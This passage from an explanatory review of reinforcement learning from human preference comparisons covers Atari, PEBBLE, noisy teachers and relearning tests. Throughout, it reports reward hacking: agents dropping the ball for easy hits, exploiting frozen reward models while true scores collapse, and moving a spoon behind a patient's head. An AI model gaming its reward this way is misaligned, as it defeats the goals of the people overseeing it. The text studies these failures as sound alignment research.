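Ibarz and colleagues report in their summary that combining recordings with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, though their detailed results list only *Private Eye* as an exception. In six games, the combination did better in every setup, even the one with the fewest comparisons.

The agents were superhuman in *Pong* and *Enduro* in the sense that they outscored the expert game tester who made the recordings, but the tester was not strong at either game. In *Pong*, where scores range from −21 to 21, the tester averaged −8 and the agent reached 19. In *Enduro*, the tester averaged 641 and the agent reached at least 1,200.

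Recorded demonstrations helped most in games where exploration is hard. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*, and in *Hero* extra comparisons didn't help. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with recordings and about 1,100 comparisons beat an agent with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, made a significant difference, and half of them did about as well as the full set. A referee for NIPS 2018, which published the work, wondered whether annotators should spend their time on more demonstrations instead of comparisons. The plateau at half the recordings suggests that more from the same player would have added little.

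Demonstrations hurt the agent's performance in *Enduro*, because the margin loss kept pushing it to imitate a player it had already outperformed. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, pointed out that the method favours demonstrations whenever they conflict with comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss during training. Scores rose in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the agent still needed the player's guidance, so a fixed schedule can't suit both kinds of game.

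The reliance on recordings also made the agent fragile. The researchers had accidentally blacked out the score in a slightly different place in the recordings than in the agent's own games. This mismatch cut scores to zero in the games where the agent relied most on recordings. Adding noise and stronger regularisation to make the agent more robust hurt performance significantly.

The agent did badly at *Seaquest*, a submarine game, in every setup because it never learned to surface for air. The synthetic labels included a small penalty for the end of a game, but the extra time to shoot enemies that the agent gained by staying down outweighed it. The comparisons also didn't capture how many more points rescuing divers earns than shooting enemies, since a comparison between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as one between 10 and 100.

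### Comparison with a policy gradient agent and the true reward

Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores with those of Christiano and colleagues' policy gradient agent, which had learned from comparisons alone, and with those of DQfD trained on the true reward. The table shows approximate average scores. The first two score columns are for agents trained without recordings. The Q-learning agent learned from 6,800 comparisons and the policy gradient agent from 5,500. The third score column is for an agent trained with recordings and automatic comparisons in addition to the 6,800 synthetic labels.

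| Game | Q-learning, comparisons only | Policy gradient, comparisons only | Q-learning, comparisons and recordings | DQfD, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beamrider* | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Breakout* | 100 | 20 | 85 | 310 |
| *Enduro* | 1,600 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| *Hero* | – | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | – | – | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Pong* | 19 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
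| *Private Eye* | – | – | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Q\*bert* | 5,800 | 13,000 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,000 | 1,200 | 500 | 12,400 |

Neither type of agent was better overall when learning from comparisons alone. The two largest gaps probably reflect how well each algorithm suits the game, so they are weak evidence about learned rewards. The policy gradient agent scored zero in *Enduro* because of the exploration problem that also held it back on the true reward. In *Beamrider*, Hester and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on the true reward without recordings, and it reached only about 5,400, so a better reward model would probably not have raised the Q-learning agent's score to the policy gradient agent's 10,000. Small differences mean little, since the Q-learning agent did better with 3,400 comparisons than with 6,800 in both *Beamrider* and *Q\*bert*.

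These scores show that a value-based agent can learn while its reward model is still changing, at least when rewards are recomputed for every batch and carefully scaled. Doubt about this had led Christiano and colleagues to avoid Q-learning. However, Ibarz and colleagues couldn't stabilise versions of Q-learning that predict the whole distribution of future rewards, and training also became unstable when the agent and the reward model shared network weights.

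The agent trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored lower than DQfD with the true reward in seven of the nine games, reaching about a third of DQfD's score in *Hero* and a twenty-fifth in *Seaquest*. DQfD had an advantage because it received a reward at every step, while the annotator judged less than 1% of steps.

In *Private Eye*, unusually, the agent with the learned reward outscored DQfD with the true reward, 52,000 to 42,500. Hester and colleagues had scored about 43,000 with imitation alone, so adding the true reward did not help in this game. The learned reward helped only when the reward model also trained on the automatic comparisons, which marked the human player's clips as better. Training on the other comparisons alone seriously damaged the agent's play. Much of the agent's success therefore came from being rewarded for resembling an expert, who averaged 72,000.

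### Where human labels did worse

Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning provided the human labels. They were instructed to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Agents trained on their labels did about as well as agents trained on synthetic labels in most games and better in *Beamrider*, but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Each condition had only one human-labelled run.

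In *Breakout* and *Pong*, the contractors gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward model learned to assign high reward to hits, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The contractors' preference was sensible for a clip of under two seconds, in which a hit is often the best thing that happens, but it was the wrong reward to maximise over a whole game.

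In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors marked clips down when the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. Annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They meant to encourage the agent, but their preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where it repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

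The contractors' answers disagreed with the true reward in 5 to 10% of cases. To isolate the effect of such errors, the researchers added random mistakes to synthetic labels. At those rates, the mistakes did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewards in that game are so rare that most pairs of clips show none, which leaves few informative answers to outweigh the wrong ones. The reward model allows for 10% of answers being random, which covers an error rate of only 5%, because half of all random answers are right.

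The same NIPS referee worried that the synthetic labels were simply helping the agent reconstruct the game's own reward. The objection is reasonable, because the headline scores all came from synthetic labels. Those scores show that Q-learning can maximise a reward recovered from a few thousand consistent answers. The runs with human labels are better evidence of what happens when no score is available, and in three of the nine games the contractors taught the agent something other than the game's objective.

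### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also ran a relearning test in each game, training a new agent with the frozen reward model from their most successful run. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. It might have been expected to learn faster, since its reward was accurate from the start and never changed.

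In those three games, the predicted reward the agent collected kept rising during training while its true score collapsed. Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values can't explain this by itself, because the rising curve shows predicted reward the agent actually obtained. The agent had found behaviour that earned high reward from the reward model but scored poorly in the game.

Leike and colleagues list *Hero* among the games where the learned reward tracked the true one well over stretches of 1,000 steps, but this good fit did not reveal that the reward model could fail when used to train a new agent. They measured the fit on play by an agent trained with the reward model, so the check covered the situations in which the reward model had received corrections. A new agent can stray outside those situations.

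The match was also looser over short stretches than long ones, and Ibarz and colleagues think this made some reward models exploitable. Suppose a model rewards the agent both for approaching a prize and for collecting it. The total is about right for an agent that walks straight to the prize, but another agent could earn more by hovering nearby.

### Whether continuing feedback prevents reward hacking

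The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that continuing feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. The proposed mechanism is that once an exploit becomes common in the agent's play, it appears in the clips, the annotator marks it down, and the reward model stops rewarding it. Some of the ordinary runs fit this account, since the true score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, and then recovered.

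However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the frozen condition both stops the comparisons and trains a new agent from scratch. Freezing the reward model while continuing to train the original agent would have separated these two changes. The published learning curves also show only one run per game, so they establish that the failure can happen but not how often.

Under the full schedule, the annotator received roughly 50 new pairs of clips per round at first but only about five by the end of training. Five pairs showed 250 of the round's 100,000 steps, and the program chose them at random, so a rare exploit could go unnoticed for many rounds.

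The labels in the frozen-reward test came from the true score, so they simulated an annotator who recognises every exploit. Human annotators missed some. Contractors gave feedback throughout training in *Pong* and *Breakout*, but the reward model still rewarded the agent for dropping the ball. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to a misaligned reward and don't count it as hacking, though the agent similarly got a high learned reward and a poor true score. More comparisons can't correct an error that annotators keep making. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) traces the risk of manipulation to learning the reward during training, because the agent can then optimise the human's feedback.

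Even where continuing feedback kept the agent from exploiting the reward model, the model remained exploitable. Each of the nine frozen reward models came from a full run of feedback and had been used to train one successful agent, but in three cases the next agent learned to exploit the model. Researchers could see the collapse only because Atari games have a known score. On a task with no known reward, the learned reward would have shown steady improvement, and someone would have had to watch the agent to notice the problem.

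Later evidence from language models also suggests that repeated feedback reduces exploitation of the reward model but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected synthetic comparisons, then retrained the reward model and the policy. Exploitation tended to shrink over the rounds, but gains levelled off after about three, and some exploitation remained after four. They used a policy gradient method, so the remaining exploitation isn't specific to Q-learning.

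Leike and colleagues point out that such feedback, however much of it there is, can only correct what the agent has already done. In a video game, an agent that exploits the learned reward loses some points before the next comparisons correct it, but a robot could do real harm in that time.

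## 2021: relabelling stored experience to save human labels

Continuing feedback depends on people, who answer questions slowly. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 participants compared about 8.7 pairs of clips a minute, and very similar clips slowed them down. At that rate, 1,400 comparisons take about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and 25,000 take about 48 hours. A simulator can generate new experience continuously, so human answers are the scarce resource.

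Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued in *PEBBLE* that off-policy learning lets an agent learn more from each human answer. A policy gradient agent discards its experience after each update, so it needs more steps to learn a task, and people have to supervise it for longer. An off-policy agent learns from each stored transition many times. If the program also recomputes the stored rewards after each round of comparisons, a new answer can improve what the agent learns from all its stored experience. Because reusing experience reduces the number of human answers only indirectly, by reducing the number of steps, experiments have to count the answers to test this argument.

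### One stored transition

Suppose the replay buffer holds a transition with a reward of 0.5, and the discounted value of the next state is 1.8, so the target is 2.3. After training on new comparisons, the reward model outputs −0.5 for the same transition. The target should fall to 1.3, but it only does if the program recomputes the stored reward. Otherwise, every update that draws this transition pulls the Q-value towards 2.3.

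The buffer may also mix rewards from several versions of the reward model. If half the records of the same transition have a reward of 0.5 and the other half have −0.5, the Q-network learns from an average reward of 0, which neither version assigned.

PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored transition each time the reward model changes. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues avoided outdated rewards by computing rewards each time the program drew a batch. Neither approach corrects the value of 1.8, because it comes from the Q-network. Relabelling therefore only partly answers the moving-reward objection to Q-learning.

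### How PEBBLE works

PEBBLE trains an agent in five stages and repeats the last four.

1. **Exploration without a task reward.** For the first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is log ‖*s* − *s*ₖ‖, where *s*ₖ is the *k*-th nearest state in the replay buffer. A distance of 2 gives a reward of 0.69, and a distance of 0.1 gives −2.3. The agent learns to move in varied ways, so the first clips show more than random twitching.
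2. **Query selection.** The program cuts clips from the replay buffer and forms a large batch of pairs. It keeps the pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to 50%, and a teacher compares them.
3. **Reward learning.** Three reward models train on the answers. Each has an output between −1 and 1, so the scale of the rewards can't drift upwards as training continues.
4. **Relabelling.** The program recomputes the rewards of the whole buffer, including the transitions from the exploration stage.
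5. **Agent learning.** The agent acts, stores new transitions and trains on samples from the buffer. On the walking and running tasks, the next round of comparisons came after 20,000 steps.

The exploration stage replaces the human recordings that Ibarz and colleagues used to start training their agents. It also suits off-policy learning, because the agent can learn the task from transitions it collected before it had any information about the task.

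The fifth stage uses soft actor-critic (SAC). Its Q-network minimises the soft Q-function loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(Q(s,a) - \hat r - \gamma \bar V(s')\bigr)^2\right]$$

$$\bar V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'\mid s')\right]$$

Here r̂ is the relabelled reward, Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the Q-network, and π is the actor's policy. The term −α log π(*a′*|*s′*) adds value when the actor keeps its choice of action varied, and α sets the size of this bonus. The actor trains to minimise

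$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \log \pi(a\mid s) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

which favours actions with high Q-values but penalises the actor for becoming too predictable.

PEBBLE uses SAC, so it is an actor-critic method rather than pure Q-learning. A Q-learning target uses the highest Q-value among the next actions, whereas SAC averages over the actions the actor would take. Relabelling works the same way in both because it changes only the learned reward, r̂.

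### Results with synthetic labels

Lee and colleagues first tested PEBBLE on three simulated robots: a two-legged runner (Cheetah), a two-legged walker (Walker) and a four-legged walker (Quadruped). A program compared the clips without error, using the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. The baseline was Christiano and colleagues' method rebuilt with PPO, a more recent policy gradient algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 comparisons, the baseline performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward.

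Measuring each method against its own ceiling keeps a simple difference between SAC and PPO from deciding the result. But PEBBLE also differed from the PPO baseline in its exploration stage and its rule for choosing pairs. The baseline improved on Walker and Quadruped when Lee and colleagues added the exploration stage to it, so off-policy learning doesn't explain all of PEBBLE's advantage.

Relabelling alone substantially improved performance on Quadruped with 1,400 comparisons, and adding exploration before the first comparisons improved it further. This is direct evidence that outdated rewards harm an agent that learns from a replay buffer, though it comes from one task.

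PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. It was allowed many more answers for these, up to 10,000 comparisons on four tasks and 25,000 or 50,000 on the other two. At 8.7 comparisons a minute, one person would need 96 hours to answer 50,000. PEBBLE made human teaching practical for some walking robots, but for the harder arm tasks it still depended on a program to judge the comparisons.

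### Asking about outdated behaviour

Relabelling keeps the rewards in the buffer current, but the stored behaviour still becomes outdated. When the program draws clips from the whole buffer, people may end up comparing clumsy movements that the agent no longer makes. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, in a task where the agent had to cross a square to a goal, PEBBLE often chose clips of places that its current policy rarely visited.

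To fix this, they drew clips only from the most recent attempts, usually the last ten, and took half of each training batch from the same attempts. They also cut each labelled pair into many shorter pairs with the same label. On six locomotion tasks, this beat PEBBLE by a wide margin with the same number of comparisons. Drawing 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the whole buffer instead made the results worse.

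Saving labels this way may make the reward model less reliable. Hu and colleagues deliberately trade accuracy across all states for accuracy in the states the agent currently visits. That helps while new comparisons keep arriving, but on some tasks their agents stopped improving once the comparisons ended. A new agent trained on the frozen reward model would start in states that the latest clips no longer cover, and Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

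### Robots taught by the researchers

Lee and colleagues also taught robots themselves, comparing one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had needed 900. With 200 comparisons, Quadruped learned to wave a front leg.

Walker is the most telling case for alignment. An agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward learned to walk on one leg and still got the maximum score. The researchers could see that something was wrong with this gait, and with 200 comparisons they taught Walker to use both legs more naturally.

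This result also limits what the benchmark scores can show. The synthetic labels came from the same kind of hand-written reward, so a reward model that reproduced it perfectly would also give high reward to walking on one leg. Matching SAC on the true reward shows that the agent recovered that hand-written reward, which may differ from what people want.

The human trainers were the paper's authors. They knew how the reward model learned and what behaviour they wanted, so their answers were probably more consistent than those of ordinary users. The demonstrations show that 50 to 200 good answers can be enough, but they do not show that most people would give such answers.

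### Teachers who make mistakes

To test less ideal teachers, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) created *B-Pref*, a benchmark with six simulated teachers. All of them judge clips by the true reward, but five do so imperfectly or decline to choose between some clips:

- Oracle always prefers the clip with the higher total reward.
- Stoc chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it makes more mistakes when two clips are close.
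- Mistake gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- Skip declines to answer when neither clip earns much reward.
- Equal calls two clips equally good when their totals are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.

The benchmark covers two walking tasks and two robot arm tasks. PEBBLE beat the PPO baseline on most of them, with especially large gains on the arm tasks. Both agents had the exploration stage and the same rule for choosing pairs, so this comparison is better evidence for off-policy learning than the original one. But wrong answers from Stoc and Mistake often made both agents perform poorly.

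Lee and colleagues tried the usual allowance for errors on Walker with the Mistake teacher, assuming, as Christiano and colleagues had, that 10% of answers were random. This improved results only marginally.

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reported exact scores for PEBBLE with these teachers and raised the error rate to 30%. The table shows average scores out of 1,000 for Walker and Quadruped, and success rates for pressing a button.

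| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% |
| 10% wrong answers | 749 | – | 93% |
| 30% wrong answers | 431 | 125 | 22% |

When 30% of the answers were wrong, performance collapsed, even though these agents received twice as many labels as those with 10% wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to the Q-network, which PEBBLE restarts from scratch after the exploration stage while keeping the actor. A faulty reward model then produces faulty Q-values, which cause the actor to lose useful movements it had already learned.

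Equal and Skip led to better scores than Oracle on Quadruped, as they had in *B-Pref*. This is probably because Oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost the same, which teaches the reward model to exaggerate a trivial difference. Scores on Quadruped varied widely between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, letting people say they see no difference seems to help and takes no extra effort.

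RIME tries to detect wrong answers. It ignores those with a very low probability under the reward model, and reverses those with a probability below 1 in 1,000. Before the first comparisons, it also trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward, so that the agent can keep its Q-network. With 30% wrong answers, RIME scored 741 on Walker and succeeded 80% of the time on the button task.

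This filter could conflict with the purpose of continuing feedback. If an agent has found a way to exploit the reward model, the model will assign a very low probability to a person's correct objection, and RIME might then discard or even reverse it. Cheng and colleagues allow more surprising answers early in training, but their simulated errors were random, so the experiments don't test this case.

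Real people can make more mistakes than most simulated teachers. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach the one-legged robot a backflip. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, though some of the disagreement may reflect different ideas of a good backflip. RIME learned repeated backflips from their 100 answers, while PEBBLE did much worse, although 50 answers had been enough in the original PEBBLE experiments. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), four users gave 48 comparisons for each agent on a reaching task, and the agents performed worse when the users' answers agreed less often with the true reward.

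### A traffic light trained on a language model's preferences

*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) avoids the shortage of human answers by not asking people at all. A deep Q-network controls the traffic lights at a simulated crossroads, choosing every five seconds which of four groups of lanes gets a green light. Because there are only four actions, the agent needs no actor, so this is pure Q-learning.

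A program turns each clip into text describing the state of the lights, the traffic in each lane, how many vehicles got through and the carbon emitted. The language model GPT-4.1 nano assesses each clip in a pair, compares the two, and answers 1 or 2, or 0 if it is unsure. Three reward models train on the answers, and the program relabels the entire replay buffer after each update, as in PEBBLE. A human contributes only a written instruction before training begins.

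In the first experiment, the instruction was to reduce emissions with little or no loss of traffic flow. Zhao and colleagues compared the agent that used the learned reward with deep Q-networks trained on hand-written rewards. It did better overall than agents trained on traffic flow alone or emissions alone. The best agent was trained on a weighted sum of both, with the weight chosen from nine candidates. The agent with the learned reward let through a similar number of vehicles, but they emitted about 65 grams of carbon a second, compared with 60 under the best agent. It also learned more slowly for the first 20,000 steps, perhaps because its reward was still changing.

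Each run used about 20,000 comparisons, which cost between 10 and 20 US cents. A person would need about 38 hours to make that many. The program discarded the 44% of pairs for which the language model gave no confident preference.

The second experiment tested whether the wording of the instruction could steer the agent. Traffic was equally heavy in both directions. When Zhao and colleagues asked for balance, the two directions got almost equal flow. When they asked to prioritize the north–south road because of buses, its share of the flow rose to 58%. When they asked the language model to ensure high flow on that road because of possible emergency vehicles, its share rose to 77%.

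The study shows that a deep Q-network can learn from a changing reward model with relabelling and no human recordings. It is weaker evidence that such a reward captures something people can't write down. The language model received, as text, the same two quantities that the hand-written reward used, so it mainly added a judgment about how to weigh one against the other.

### What is lost without human labels

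*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) replaced PEBBLE's scripted teacher with GPT-4o mini, a small language model, on the button task. The most obvious loss at first was accuracy. Only 58.2% of the language model's answers matched the true reward, and the agent performed poorly throughout training. Accuracy rose to 64.8% when the language model was asked each question twice, with the clips in opposite order, and inconsistent answers were discarded. It rose to 72.3% when the language model also wrote better imaginary attempts for the reward model to learn from.

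Some of these errors occurred because the questions were hard to answer. Early in training, the arm may not get near the button in either clip, drifting upwards in one and to the left in the other. A program can still compare the clips' exact rewards, but a person would also struggle to choose between them.

Better models and tools have narrowed the gap. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), several small open models judged paths through a grid badly because they miscounted visits to the goal. GPT-4.1, which could write code to count them, got all 100 test pairs right. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used the newer GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three to five images of a robot arm at a time. Their best agent averaged a final success rate of 86% and matched the study's oracle baseline at opening a drawer.

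Even a more accurate language model can't fully replace a person, because it may repeat the same mistake in thousands of answers, and collecting more answers won't correct it. *DAPPER* (2025) found that models used to compare robot videos also tend to be overconfident, so a confident answer is a poor sign that the model has interpreted the task correctly.

The person also loses the chance to discover a preference by watching. In the crossroads example, nobody checked whether 58% was what the person asking for bus priority wanted. Walker's trainers had no reason to ask it to use both legs until they saw it walk on one, and an instruction to walk forward quickly would not have covered this. A language model might also reject the one-legged gait, but its label would be a guess about what the person wants, based on an instruction written before anyone saw the problem.

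## 2022 to 2023: learned rewards that fit the comparisons and mislead the agent

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze nine reward models and trained new agents on them. Three of the models produced agents that performed badly, although the original agents had done well. Researchers didn't know how common such failures were, or whether the usual check on a reward model would reveal them. That check measures how often the model picks the preferred behaviour in pairs it hasn't trained on. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), by Tien, He and colleagues, describes reward models that scored well above 90% on this check but still produced agents that failed.

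### Accurate predictions and failed tasks

Tien and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks: a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, one assistive robot had to feed a patient with a spoon, and another had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 324 attempts, with the share of random actions ranging from none to all. A program compared every pair of attempts by true reward, producing 52,326 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, froze it, and used it to train a new agent for a million steps.

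The table shows how often each reward model was right about 1,770 pairs from 60 further attempts, and how often the agents succeeded. The last two columns show the total learned reward each agent collected. All results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward, trained on learned reward | Learned reward, trained on true reward |
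|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

All 52,326 comparisons came from the same 324 attempts, so the training data were less varied than they appear. The test attempts contained the same mixture of expert and random behaviour. High accuracy therefore meant that the reward model was accurate on that mixture, but the new agents did things that were not in it.

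### Whether the reward or the learning was at fault

The failed agents maximised the learned reward quite successfully, but the learned reward was wrong. The last two columns of the table show that they collected more learned reward than the agents trained on the true reward in all three tasks. If they had failed because they never learned to maximise their reward, the agents trained on the true reward would have collected more learned reward, because good behaviour would still have scored higher.

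Tien and colleagues trained the reaching agent with SAC, the actor-critic method that PEBBLE also uses, and the feeding and scratching agents with PPO, a policy gradient method. None of the three agents used pure Q-learning, but the main finding should also apply to it, because any method that maximises total reward well will learn bad behaviour if the reward function gives that behaviour a higher total than good behaviour.

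The failure also occurs with discrete actions. In a fourth task, the agent had to land a simulated spacecraft by choosing among four engine settings, which a deep Q-network could handle. The agent trained on the learned reward averaged a true score of −747, compared with 179 for the agent trained on the true reward.

The experiments leave open whether Q-learning, with its bias towards overestimates, would find such errors sooner than other methods.

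### How irrelevant patterns enter the reward

In the feeding task, the true reward depends partly on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most recorded attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the patient's face. The reward model learned to reward a low *signed* difference in position instead of a short distance.

The spoon's position can be measured in centimetres from the mouth, with positive values in front and negative values behind. At positions 10, 0 and −10, a reward equal to minus the distance from the mouth gives −10, 0 and −10, while a reward equal to minus the signed position gives −10, 0 and 10. The two rewards are equal whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth, so comparisons of movements that stay there can't distinguish them. An agent that maximises the second reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

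The reaching agent folded its arm and spun it. In the training data, faster joint movement went with slightly higher true reward, so the reward model learned to give a small bonus for speed. This bonus did no harm at the speeds in the recordings, but it became large when the arm spun far faster than it ever had in the data. The reward model correctly ranked a successful reach above a folded arm, but it gave its highest totals to folding and spinning together.

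Joint speed is a spurious feature, one that correlates with preferred behaviour but isn't a reason for the preference. When Tien and colleagues removed such features from the reward model's input, the reaching agent performed much better. Removing them didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position does matter in that task and the reward model had learned its effect incorrectly.

A reward model can also mislead the agent when its inputs leave out relevant information. In a separate feeding experiment, an agent succeeded 97% of the time when its reward model's inputs included everything the preferences depended on, but only 4% of the time when they left out information about the food. The second agent brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. An agent without that information still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. A robot may therefore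 be able to do a task without information that its reward model needs to judge it.

Tien and colleagues tried several of the simulated teachers from *B-Pref*, including Stoc, which chooses at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, and Skip, which declines to compare two poor attempts. With either of these two, the reward models' test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect teacher, but the agents did far worse. Skip had done no harm in the PEBBLE experiments. One possible reason is that PEBBLE kept collecting comparisons, whereas Tien and colleagues used a fixed set, in which skipping removed much of the evidence about bad behaviour.

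HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was the one exception. Once there were 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward ranked the expert about as high as the new agent, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### When a better original agent leaves a worse reward

Even in HalfCheetah, a reward model can be bad if its comparisons come from the agent's own training. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained agents and reward models together, then ran relearning tests to see whether the learned rewards could train new agents. They argue that if a reward can't do this, it hasn't captured the task, and the original method has at most learned a policy with the reward's help.

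Their HalfCheetah agents learned with SAC and relabelled their replay buffers, as in PEBBLE. Each reward model received 2,000 synthetic comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the agent trained between rounds, from about 20,000 to about 160,000 steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each model.

More training between rounds improved the original agents but lowered the true scores of the new agents. Choosing the setting by the original agent's performance alone would have selected the worst learned reward.

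McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of clips was the cause. An agent that trained for longer between rounds soon ran well, so nearly all its clips showed good running. With less training between rounds, the clips ranged from bad to good, including the poor behaviour a new agent starts with. The researchers saw this difference, but they didn't test the explanation by changing the clips directly.

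This would explain why Tien and colleagues got a usable reward for the same kind of robot, since their recordings ranged from expert to random by design. It also suggests a drawback to drawing clips only from the agent's latest attempts, as Hu and colleagues did.

Extra training did no harm when McKinney and colleagues repeated the experiment in a grid of 100 squares with a reward in one corner. The new agents did as well as the originals or slightly better. In such a small world, an agent either finds the best policy or barely explores, so a gradual decline in performance is unlikely.

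Other relearning tests have also gone better. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports tests in which new SAC agents trained on frozen rewards for two simulated robots, Walker and Quadruped. On Walker, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the original agents. On Quadruped, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on how many comparisons the reward model had been trained on. New agents did better with reward models that had also learned how the environment changes from step to step than with ordinary reward models.

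In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), agents trained on a frozen reward model matched agents with the true reward in five of seven tasks. The reward model seems to have learned from numerical rewards rather than comparisons, so this is only indirect evidence. In the robot tasks, the researchers froze the model when random exploration ended, before the agent began to concentrate on high-reward behaviour. Its success there fits the idea that varied data matter more than a skilled original agent.

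### Soft Q-learning in a world with two rooms

McKinney and colleagues also built a 20-by-20 grid world, small enough that they could inspect every reward. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room.

The original agent learned by soft Q-learning, which differs from ordinary Q-learning in how it values the next state:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}$$

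The logarithm of the sum acts as a softened maximum, and α controls how soft it is. If two next actions have values of 2 and 1 and α is 0.1, the result is within 0.00001 of 2. This experiment comes closest to pure Q-learning of all the relearning experiments since Atari.

For the relearning test, the researchers calculated the best soft policy for the frozen reward directly, so the new agents couldn't fail through poor exploration or unlucky training. Some did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned nearly nothing. The original agents had spent most of their time in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. Some of the networks predicted high rewards there that the data didn't support, and the new agents went to collect them.

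A simplified version shows the arithmetic. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stands in a room it knows, where every step earns 1. Staying forever is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10$$

A second room, one unrewarded step away, is worth 0. None of the comparisons include it, and the reward model happens to predict 1.5 per step there. The agent therefore values being in that room at 15 and walking over to it at 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Staying in its current room is worth 10, so the agent leaves.

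The original agent may never have run into this problem, either because it settled in the first room early or because new comparisons of clips from the second room would have lowered the prediction.

### Averaging several reward models

The prediction of 1.5 was an accident of one network's training, and another network would probably have made a different guess. Suppose four more reward models predict 0.2 per step in the second room. The average of all five is

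$$\frac{1.5 + 4 \times 0.2}{5} = 0.46$$

The second room then looks worth 4.6 and the walk to it 4.14, so the agent stays where it is. To keep it there, averaging only has to bring the prediction below 1.11 per step, where leaving would look as good as staying. The prediction is still wrong, since the room is actually worth 0.

Christiano and colleagues had already averaged a group of reward models, called an ensemble, in this way. When McKinney and colleagues used an ensemble of five, every new agent in the two-room grid did at least as well as its original. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agents, so its benefit was visible only in a relearning test. The researchers warn that what helped in their small worlds may not help in larger ones.

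Averaging works only if the models make different mistakes. If all five had predicted 1.5, the average would be 1.5 and the agent would leave. Models trained on samples of the same comparisons tend to share any error that the comparisons encourage. In the feeding task, almost every approach came from the front, so five reward models would probably all have learned the signed difference. An ensemble therefore works well against random guesses about unseen places but does little to correct spurious features.

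### What a small error guarantees

An imperfect reward model can still be useful if its error is small in every situation, because then the agent can't lose much. Let *r* be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than *e*.

Consider first a policy that stays the same while the reward changes. Each step contributes an error of at most *e*, discounted like the reward itself, so the policy's value changes by at most

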